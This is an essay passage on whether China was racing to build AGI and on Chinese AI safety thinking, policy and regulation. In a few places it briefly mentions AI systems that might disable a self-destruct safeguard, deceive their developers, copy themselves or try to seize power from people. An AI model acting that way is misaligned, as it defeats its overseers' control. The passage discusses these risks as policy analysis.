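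There is also good evidence that Chinese institutions were funding research on more general AI. Much of it comes from CSET, the think tank whose early work had reassured Washington about Chinese capabilities. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modeling human cognition. In July 2022, CSET published a study of who in China was taking steps toward "general AI." In a summary quoted by OODA Loop (2022), CSET researchers wrote that pursuing such AI was part of China's strategy to lead the world by 2030.

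CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine, and called this "a matter of state policy" in a one-page summary.

These findings are weaker than they sound, partly because of what the terms mean. In the July 2022 study, CSET looked for broadly capable AI that works autonomously in unfamiliar circumstances, which might include a robot that can cope with a kitchen it hasn't seen before. CSET rejected the term AGI and its usual association with human-level ability. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial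 intelligence."

Scientific papers also show what researchers are interested in, but they are weak evidence of how much their government is spending. If anything, the papers in CSET's study are evidence against a secret sprint. Belfield suggested that one sign of a sprint would be that leading researchers "go dark" and stop publishing, and these papers show that Chinese researchers were still publishing.

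No public evidence from 2015 to 2022 shows China spending close to $70 billion a year on AGI. Its subsidies for the whole chip industry were about $15 billion a year, and a university and a startup trained one of its best language models in 2022 on 96 servers.

In 2017, Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI, according to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch."

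China might also define winning differently. Ding's Senate testimony shows that he came to judge countries by how widely they use a technology. He returned to the difference between inventing AI and spreading it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Inside China's AI Strategy* (2025), which also discussed whether the United States and China are in an arms race. By this standard, a country could win by putting fairly good AI into every factory and hospital, even if someone else built AGI first. This reading fits the numerical targets in the 2017 plan, which are for industry size. But a country trying to win this way might still change its mind once AGI looked close.

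### Early warnings about race talk

In November 2017, four months after the State Council issued the plan, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper considered the dangers of the race narrative separately from the dangers of an actual race. Among the dangers it listed were cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the narrative had some basis, because research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced large ambitions. But an American who wrongly believes that China is racing will cut the same corners as one who is right. The paper shared the best paper award at an AI ethics conference in 2018.

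That November, Foreign Affairs published *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review of Lee's *AI Superpowers* by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding. They wrote that a Google search for "AI arms race" had returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and now returned more than 50,000. They admired Lee's account of Chinese technology companies but thought he exaggerated China's advantages and risked making an already hostile conversation worse. Lee did compare AI competition to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. The reviewers thought the comparison came too late in the book to change the impression it made, and they cited the Economist headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail."

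The reviewers' most useful point about intentions was that Chinese plans usually deliver less than they promise. Two American analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of its advantage, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung spent on its chip business in 2017 alone. The reviewers added that big Chinese science projects have often served as pretexts for moving money from good laboratories to well-connected ones. Published targets are therefore weaker evidence that China was racing than they appear.

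They still wanted the United States to fund basic research and act against technology theft. They feared a full return to Cold War thinking, which might lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

Others made similar arguments over the next few months. In *AGI*, the slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) divided the supposed race into many competitions, including those for researchers, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the arms race narrative rested on a mistaken view of the risks from AI and that the narrative itself added new risks.

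### Belfield's two false races

Belfield's post is the community's most detailed argument that a race with China might not exist. He drew on two episodes in which brilliant, well-meaning Americans wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy.

President Roosevelt approved the American atomic program in October 1941. Many of the scientists who had pushed for it were Jewish refugees from Europe, and they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy element. In June 1942, however, the Nazis decided against a full program of their own. Their experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the regime needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

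The Americans carried on with the Manhattan Project, not knowing that there was no German program to deter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this from a British colleague in the fall of 1944 and became the only scientist to resign. Officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling the others why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Belfield thought the project might have brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early.

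The second episode began in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, when an official study, the Gaither Report, warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, perhaps sooner, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, compared with about forty for the United States.

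The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages." Ellsberg realized that Khrushchev could have built many more in the three years since the first Soviet test and had chosen not to. So the analysts at RAND had been wrong about the Soviet Union's aims as well as the number of missiles it had. Belfield estimated that the American sprint brought the missile buildup forward by about five years.

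He added two shorter examples. In the mid-1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to counter what it believed were hundreds of Soviet ones, when the Soviet Union had only 30 of the feared type. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made the same mistake. It secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history, partly because it assumed the United States was cheating on a treaty, although President Nixon had closed the American program.

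Belfield saw a resemblance between RAND and the AI safety community. Ellsberg and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect, and Belfield had heard people who worried about AI say the same thing. He feared that such people would one day become convinced of an "AGI gap," meaning that a dangerous rival had perhaps a 10 percent chance of building AGI first, and would help launch a sprint to build it. At 0.4 percent of American GDP, the sprint would cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project started out of fear of a Chinese one. If the Chinese project didn't exist, the sprint would only bring AGI sooner, before anyone had made it safe.

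### Objections to the comparison

A commenter named Christian accused Belfield of hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and wrongly dismissing the threat might have left a murderous regime with a nuclear monopoly. Christian argued that people that uncertain about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes instead of defaulting to skepticism. Belfield largely agreed, and his post had already called the scientists "arguably right" to act on what they knew. He replied that accurate information would have been very valuable in 1942 and 1957, but that the buildup continued even after it arrived in 1944 and 1961.

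Another reader, Stefan, pointed out that people also underestimate their rivals. Belfield had mentioned in passing that the United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. It took four years, with a lot of help from spies. Belfield did not use this case in his conclusions, and Stefan thought he should have surveyed all the relevant history before drawing lessons from two cases that happened to fit. Belfield admitted that the post would be "quite clearly" inadequate as an argument about how often such mistakes happen. He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to get people to check whether they were in a race before they started racing.

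A third exchange was about when a race begins. A reader asked whether the United States and Germany had been racing until 1942, in which case the lesson might be to keep checking. Belfield answered that neither country was spending enough before then for its effort to count as a sprint. Somebody suggested in reply that sprints start at a slower pace.

In July 2022 Belfield took the argument to policymakers in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article written with Christian Ruhl, who was probably the Christian in the comments. The article is more guarded than the post. Belfield and Ruhl say that not all sprints are mistaken and that American scientists were "surely right" to begin theirs in 1942. Citing the AI expert Missy Cummings, they also say that AI might be especially prone to false alarms because a country can fake progress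 in software fairly easily, and its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match progress that does not exist.

Belfield's cases are good evidence that intelligent people with access to secrets can be badly wrong about what a rival is doing, and that a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. But China could have been racing to build AGI in 2022 even though Ellsberg was wrong about a rival in 1958, so finding out requires evidence about China itself.

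The comparison also fits the call to speed up better than it fits the China objection. Belfield was warning against a crash program, while most people who made the objection only wanted American companies to continue as they were. Nazi Germany never built a bomb, but the Soviet Union later built both atomic bombs and a large missile force. An objector could say the Soviets would have done so anyway, and Belfield could answer that they got the bomb sooner because the Americans had gone first.

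Atomic bombs and missiles also differed from AI in having no private customers, so once a government decided against a crash program, nobody else in the country was going to run one. AI companies can raise money from investors, so they may be racing even if their government is not.

### Gwern's fast follower

In November 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that China was not racing to build AGI: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." Larks (2024) reposted this influential account in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern relied on a podcast that the physicist Steve Hsu had recorded during a trip to China. Gwern thought that Chinese science discouraged daring research but was superb at following up once someone else had shown that a thing worked. Gwern also thought that Chinese leaders were more worried about chips, Taiwan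 and an aging population than about AGI, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top. Gwern expected China to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply.

A commenter, 1a3orn, then posted the transcript, which didn't quite match. Hsu had indeed described a "quiet confidence" among Chinese scientists and investors, but it was confidence that China would not fall far behind "in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He had also mentioned national plans to build the data centers and chips this would take. Hsu later clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, and that Chinese institutions do pursue obvious big wins, including AI.

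Gwern was therefore probably right that China was not trying to get to AGI first, but wrong to suggest that it hardly cared. All of this rests on one visitor's private conversations, which Hsu said he could not describe in detail. The difference between Gwern's version and Hsu's matters for the China objection because a country that is building its own chips and data centers to keep up is less likely to stall during a Western pause.

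Two months later DeepSeek released R1, and people on LessWrong argued about whether it had proved Gwern wrong. One commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* thought it had not, because a company's success does not show that a state is racing. By the same standard, the commenter added, the United States was not racing either, though some American companies were. But the commenter also thought DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

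### The Chinese state and Chinese companies since 2025

The Chinese government's public documents still contain little about AGI. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into other industries. But the 15th Five-Year Plan, which came out in March 2026, includes one cautious phrase on the subject, that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence."

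The government's actions are better evidence than its publications. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need. Some signs point the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Both suggest that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but neither shows that the investment or the travel warning is meant to advance AGI.

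Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to it and thinks a true AGI would need to interact with the physical world.

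Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), described China as running several races at once. Chinese developers want to keep pace with the best American models, but also to make AI cheap to run, get it to as many users as possible and build robots. Apart from some company founders, Chan said, people in China do not talk much about AGI.

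In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China was not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public," as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. Two of the three had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that no race to AGI was under way yet.

This apparent consensus rests on fewer people than the number of sources suggests. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh for the view that Americans invented the race story, and the Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with him. Outsiders also cannot see China's internal debates, as Abiri notes, so they rely on public statements and visible spending. Belfield's cases are another reason for caution, because a government that had decided to race might hide it.

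Still, the evidence against a Chinese state sprint for AGI is fairly good, and it was better in 2022. There is also good evidence that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, which may be enough to support the China objection. If American laboratories had stopped, DeepSeek would have needed only money, chips and a government that left it alone to pass them eventually, not a Manhattan Project. The third premise is therefore false if it means that China was sprinting, but more plausible if it means that somebody in China would have kept going.

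### Whether race talk helped to bring the race about

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of a race might start one. In the United States, at least, such talk has been useful to people who want faster AI development. Transformer traces it from Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, in which he warned that restricting face recognition would leave America behind China, to the 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

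Some of these people no doubt believed what they were saying. American companies also had other reasons to hurry, since they were competing with each other for customers, researchers and investors. They now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, well above the $84 billion a year that Belfield imagined for a government sprint. Fear of China helped them avoid regulation, but they would probably have spent most of this money anyway.

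On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, Grace also distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation where going fast is each person's best selfish move. She argues that those who say they have to race are claiming that racing is in each person's selfish interest, but usually their only evidence is that many people are building AI fast. If they are mistaken about the incentives, they may also be wrong to assume that nobody could persuade the other side to slow down.

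The effect on China is harder to establish. Hsu reported that American chip controls had led Chinese companies and officials to work together. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very difficult for people in China arguing for safety rules. Gwern expects the largest effect to come later, if the United States builds AGI first and Xi declares a national emergency to catch up.

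Critics of race talk say that it is self-fulfilling and that China is still not racing to AGI, after nearly a decade of Americans saying that it was. These claims are in tension, but both can be true if the effect is slow, or if China responds mainly to actions such as the chip controls and pays little attention to speeches. So far, though, race talk has had its clearest effect on American policy.

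## What Chinese officials and researchers said about AI risk

The fourth premise of the China objection is that Chinese developers would take less care over safety than Western ones. Some Westerners even assumed that nobody in China discussed AI safety. In 2018 Ding listed this belief among four myths about Chinese AI, and he had good evidence against it. But holding conferences on AI ethics does not prevent a country from building a dangerous AGI.

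The phrase "AI safety in China" covers several activities that have little to do with each other. Companies and ministries publish ethics statements in which they promise that AI will be fair and serve humanity. Regulators write rules about what algorithms may recommend and what content they may produce. Some scientists and philosophers worry that people will lose control of AGI, and alignment researchers look for ways to prevent that. By late 2022 China had many ethics statements, some of the world's strictest algorithm rules, a few prominent people who worried about losing control, and hardly any alignment researchers.

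The table lists the main Chinese documents from before ChatGPT.

| Date | Document | Who wrote it | Standing | What it contains on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | The 2017 plan | State Council | National policy | An unexplained reference to "robot alienation" |
| November 2017 | Book on AI strategy | Tencent Research Institute and a government think tank | None | A chapter on the Asilomar principles |
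| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of AI, with universities and companies | Voluntary | A call for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
| June 2019 | National governance principles | Government expert committee | Official but not binding | A call to study the risks of more advanced AI |
| June 2021 | Paper on the security risks of AGI | Peking University researchers | Journal article | The whole paper |
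| September 2021 | National ethical norms | Government expert committee | Official but not binding | People must always be able to stop an AI system |
| March 2022 (in force) | Rules on recommendation algorithms | Internet regulator and three other agencies | Binding | Nothing |
| November 2022 (issued) | Rules on "deep synthesis" | Internet regulator and two ministries | Binding | Nothing |

The binding rules have nothing to do with AGI, and the documents that discuss AGI bind nobody.

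### The 2017 plan and "robot alienation"

In the 2017 plan, translated by DigiChina, the State Council promised to "minimize risk, and ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI." It set deadlines for rules as well as for industry: the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the first AI laws and a system for assessing and controlling AI security by 2025, and a more complete set of laws by 2030. The council wanted designers to be accountable for their algorithms, regulators to monitor how companies applied them, and researchers to develop tests for risk, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand why a system acts as it does). It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term.

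Three weeks after the plan came out, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (fortyeridania, 2017) pointed LessWrong readers to an American analysis of it. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, then retranslated the section on safety. Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security," and the published translation used "security" throughout, although the section covers both. English readers tend to associate "security" with keeping out hackers and spies, and "safety" with preventing accidents.

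The State Council's plan puzzled readers by listing "robot alienation" among the major problems that countries should study together. Wei Dai explained that the Chinese term usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, and that it hardly ever appeared online next to the word for robot except in this plan. Wei Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots "developing alien/unaligned values." The AI researcher David Krueger passed on a friend's guess that they meant workers losing their jobs to robots.

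The context slightly favors Wei Dai's reading, since the State Council put the phrase beside "safety supervision" and discussed unemployment elsewhere. Ding also thought the drafters might have been anticipating misalignment, depending on how one reads their wording. But two ambiguous words in a long industrial plan are very weak evidence that China's leaders were worried about AGI.

Xi returned to the subject in October 2018, at the study session where he told China to occupy the high ground in AI. According to the official report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), he called for "healthy development" and asked officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. A month later DigiChina published a lecture that Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had given to leading members of China's legislature (Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About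 AI Competition and Policy*). Tan told them that China had to make AI secure, controllable and reliable before it could enjoy the benefits. He also considered the leap from narrow AI to general AI inevitable, and apparently saw no conflict between the two views.

### Ethics statements

The Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest internet companies, published a 500-page book on AI in November 2017, co-written with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. They devote one chapter to the Asilomar principles, where they argue that AI needs "strong regulations" and "controlling spells," in Ding's translation. In another, they wrote that China should go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation, so they also saw safety as a way for China to gain influence.

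Speakers at the book's launch disagreed about how much to worry about AI. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school thought society should embrace it and not worry too much. The head of a Beijing institute for communications law wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems in advance. Ding reports that some other leaders in Chinese AI dismissed both regulating AI and philosophizing about it.

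Chinese technology companies soon adopted principles too. Brian Tse, who worked with Ding's research group in Oxford, collected several of them for a talk in January 2019. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019) quotes Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, as saying that the "highest principle" is for AI to be safe and controllable. Tencent's principles include a precaution that any future AGI or superintelligence should serve the interests of humanity. Tencent was also trying to build AGI, which its vice president Yao Xing described as one of three strategic directions for the company's AI laboratory.

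The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 went furthest. Under the heading "Long-term Planning," the drafters called for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019). They also called for international cooperation "to avoid malicious AI race," as quoted in Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. The lead drafter was Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also taught a course meant to help students "prevent existential and potential risks" from AI. Peking University, Tsinghua, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the document. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) judged that it looked bland but advanced the global discussion.

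In 2019 the Chinese central government issued *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, written by an expert committee. It lists eight general aims, such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The committee wrote that AI should "conform to human values, ethics, and morality," in DigiChina's translation, and that researchers should keep studying the risks of more advanced systems. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms that were more specific about control. Under these norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, to stop dealing with an AI system at any time, and to shut it down.

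A Western alignment researcher would agree with these statements, but Jeffrey Ding said in a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *China’s AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, that they have no practical effect unless somebody enforces them or pays for the research. He expected Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to put profit ahead of their principles, as he thought Google, Microsoft and Amazon did. The Beijing principles, for example, encouraged research on superintelligence that almost nobody in China was doing.

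### Rules for algorithms

On March 1, 2022, the Chinese government began enforcing rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and products people see online. Companies had to let users turn off personalized recommendations and could not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Delivery companies had to consider their drivers' welfare when assigning orders. Any company whose algorithm could sway public opinion had to register it with the government and assess its security.

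On November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, regulators also issued rules on "deep synthesis," which includes deepfakes and computer-generated text. The rules, which took effect in January 2023, required companies to label realistic synthetic content, check their users' identities, and make sure users had permission before editing someone's face or voice. The United States had no comparable national law on either subject.

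These rules show that Beijing would burden its own AI companies, which some people who made the China objection assumed it would never do. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the regulators wanted to protect consumers and workers and to control what people read. Both sets of rules apply to services companies offer to the public, so a laboratory could have trained a dangerous AGI in private without breaking either.

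The rules did little to restrain the state. Gregory Allen, in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), quotes a general in the People's Armed Police who boasted of using "big data AI to fight terrorists" in Xinjiang, including a face recognition database. The government has used such systems to persecute Uighurs, millions of whom live in Xinjiang. Jeff Ding told Wiblin and Harris in the interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (2020) that censorship kept people from discussing the use of face recognition to target ethnic minorities. Chinese debates about privacy were mostly about companies that leak people's data.

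Surveillance in Xinjiang strongly supports the fear that China would misuse AGI, because the government was already misusing much simpler AI. But it is little evidence about the risk of accidents, since police can use face recognition for terrible purposes without engineers losing control of it.

### What officials told Gregory Allen

Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and executives. He found that officials had begun to worry about an AI arms race. In a speech that July, Fu Ying, vice-chair of the legislature's foreign affairs committee and a former ambassador, said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat AI posed to mankind, and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. One official told Allen privately that AI might make war more likely, because governments would be more willing to attack if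 they could send machines instead of soldiers. A scholar at a military think tank supported something like arms control for AI, but thought it would be unusually hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor.

CAICT made a similar point in a white paper that September, urging the government to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries." In the excerpts translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), CAICT traced public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It also recommended international research on biased, unreliable and opaque algorithms, but according to Tse's slides, it wanted the same research to help AI move "from narrow intelligence to general intelligence."

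Meanwhile, China was building and exporting military AI. Allen describes a Chinese company that sold the United Arab Emirates a small armed helicopter drone and advertised it as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously. A defense executive, also named Zeng Yi, told a conference that there would be "no people fighting" on future battlefields. At the United Nations, China endorsed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless.

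Allen did not conclude that the officials were lying, since governments often lament arms races while taking part in them. This seems right, and American officials have done the same. But these officials talked almost entirely about drones, cyberattacks and accidental wars. An official who fears that a drone will start a war may never have thought about an AGI that resists its makers, so Allen's report does not show whether China would have been careful with AGI.

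### People who worried about losing control

Zhou Zhihua, who runs one of China's strongest AI laboratories at Nanjing University, wrote the bluntest Chinese warning about AGI. In an early 2018 essay for the magazine of the China Computer Federation, which China's leading computer scientists read, he predicted that the arrival of "strong AI" would probably be the greatest threat to survival that humanity had faced. He told serious researchers, "you should not touch strong AI," going further than all but a few AI professors in the West had gone in public.

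In the next issue, Huang Tiejun, who chaired Peking University's computer science department, replied with the essay *Different Views on Artificial General Intelligence*. Huang had long hoped to reach AGI by imitating the brain. When Hawking and Musk signed an open letter about AI, he gave an optimistic estimate that AGI would arrive within 15 to 30 years.

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that AI might irreversibly end humanity, or at least human history. Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter #14* lists some of the conditions Zhao thought would make superintelligence safe. People would need almost unlimited energy, so that they and the machines would not compete for it. Engineers would build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to rewrite its own program. Zhao also wanted a new world political order based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"),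 an old Chinese idea of a single community that includes everyone.

Safety researchers had already found problems with devices like Zhao's bomb. A system clever enough to rewrite itself might also be able to disable the device first. But Zhao was clearly worried about the same danger they were.

The most detailed Chinese work on the subject was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), published in June by Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues at Peking University. The paper traces the risks of AGI to three sources: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. It proposes assessing an AGI by its abilities, motivations and behavior. It also recommends that researchers developing AGI make models interpretable, verify the theory behind them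 and strictly limit the values an AGI can have, and that once AGI is in use, people choose its motivations, give it human values and guard against misuse.

Much of this comes from Western safety research. The paper's references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper whose lead author was Dario Amodei. One of Bostrom's two main approaches to controlling an AI system is to select its motivations. The emphasis on consciousness is less familiar, though Tse had mentioned it as an obstacle to discussing AGI with Chinese researchers. Grace's argument requires only that an AI system pursue goals, not that it be conscious, so someone who thinks the danger begins with consciousness may underestimate the danger from a system that plans well without it.

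The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper as part of a study of national AI strategy. Gao had been the expert lecturer at Xi's 2018 study session, and he directed Peng Cheng Laboratory, which helped build PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Huang headed the Beijing Academy of AI, which announced Wu Dao 2.0 the same month the paper came out. Gao and Huang were therefore writing about the dangers of AGI while helping to build the country's largest models, much like the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their worry probably made them somewhat more careful, but they kept building the models.

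### The missing alignment researchers

Concern about AGI had produced very little technical work in China. Ding's 2018 report includes several counts, which he credits to Tse:

- Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, only one worked for a Chinese institution. This was Andrew Ng, who soon left Baidu.
- The Future of Life Institute's safety research program had supported 37 researchers and 45 publications, none of them at a Chinese institution.
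- Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the same university in Hong Kong.

These numbers partly reflect whom Western organizers knew and invited. A Chinese researcher could have been thinking about AGI for years without hearing about a grant program in Massachusetts. Even so, Ding found little when he looked. In 2019 he said that China probably had no equivalent of Bostrom's institute or the Future of Life Institute, "at least not yet," and in 2020 he described the Chinese discussion of AI safety as less mature than the Western one.

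The premise was therefore right about alignment research in 2022. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had safety teams, and no leading Chinese developer seems to have had a comparable one. A Western laboratory would have been more likely than a Chinese one to notice that its AGI was deceiving it, and to employ someone with ideas about what to do. But the advantage was not large, because nobody knew how to align an AGI and Chinese developers could read whatever Western safety researchers published.

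The comparison also depends on which Western company is used. Zhou and Huang took the danger more seriously than Mark Zuckerberg did, and Alexander used Zuckerberg's company as his example of a less careful Western rival.

### What researchers thought

There is little good survey evidence from before ChatGPT on whether Chinese AI researchers were less worried than others. Tse's slides cite one result from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues. The 352 respondents, who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 years among those from the United States.

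Tse gave no sample size for China, and the survey grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so some of the "Chinese" respondents probably worked in America. The question was also about timing rather than risk. Someone who expects AGI in 28 years rather than 76 has more reason to worry about it soon, but may also be more eager to build it.

For her own later survey, Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia. She said that perhaps a hundred replied and that "it was a lot like interacting with people in the US." She mentioned this because her friends seemed to think nothing they did could have any effect in Asia. Her experience is a fair answer to that attitude, but she gave no separate figure for China, and the replies do not show what the other 900 or so researchers thought, or what any of them would do if their employer asked them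 to skip a safety test. Allen thought that ordinary Chinese AI researchers were less concerned about military AI than their Western counterparts, though he acknowledged that his evidence was limited.

### What English speakers could have known

Most of this was available in English by early 2020, largely because of Ding and Tse. Ding's weekly newsletter, ChinAI, translated Chinese writing on AI, and Fortune (2019) described it as "widely read among China and A.I. experts." In October 2019 he presented findings from more than 70 issues at a major effective altruism conference in London (Ding, *Re-deciphering China's AI dream*). He also discussed them on podcasts from the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours, aimed at the people most likely to make or hear the China objection.

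In January 2019, Tse gave a talk at a Future of Life Institute conference on AGI. His slides quoted Zhou, Zhao and Zeng under the heading "Influential thinkers believe there is a potential existential risk." He and Ding had also translated an essay by Fu Ying, who suggested that AI might unite China, America and Russia as an invasion from Mars would. Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety.

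By 2022, people in the AI safety community had had several chances to learn that some people in China worried about AGI. But the translation effort was small and depended on very few people. Ding was a graduate student, and in *ChinAI #73* he explained that he could no longer produce 10,000-word translations every week and needed help from contributors. He said nobody had noticed Zhou's essay until his group went looking for it. Few Western safety researchers could have named Zhou. Chinese researchers, however, could cite Bostrom, and Ding thought the top Chinese thinkers read a great deal of the best English work.

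English speakers who saw only Tse's selection of quotations might have overestimated how many people in China thought like Bostrom. Ding admitted that he had called Zhao "the Bostrom of China" partly to get people to read the newsletter.

### Research, commitments and rules since 2023

Alignment research barely existed in China in 2018, but it has grown a great deal since ChatGPT. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey led by researchers at Peking University, with Gao and Tse among its coauthors, is one of the standard introductions to the field. It discusses human extinction as a serious possibility and covers the main technical methods. Its authors expect researchers to extend these methods to AI systems smarter than people.

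Concern about AI risk has also spread in China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) examined public statements by Chinese scholars and policymakers, who discussed intelligence explosions (AI that rapidly improves itself) and AI that copies itself or deceives people. But only an "influential minority" of scholars had expressed concern about existential risk, and government officials were concerned about "unhealthy" or "illegal" information. Zeng thought people were the main obstacle to humans and AI living together.

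Chinese government documents now mention loss of control explicitly. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in September 2024. The framework covers many risks that are more ordinary, but it also warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize power from people. This warning is much clearer than "robot alienation," but the framework is only guidance.

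The binding rules still mostly concern content. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion and file them with the government before offering them to the public in China. Research that stays inside a laboratory is exempt. Under security requirements that TC260 issued in early 2024, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. In the same document, the committee tells developers to watch for systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test or passing score for this.

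Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu signed an international set of safety commitments in May 2024, and that December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set that includes testing their models for dangerous behavior. Their published safety work has been less impressive. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety, and Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed. None of the seven did well; Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and Meta and xAI got Ds. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they often answer to regulators in private.

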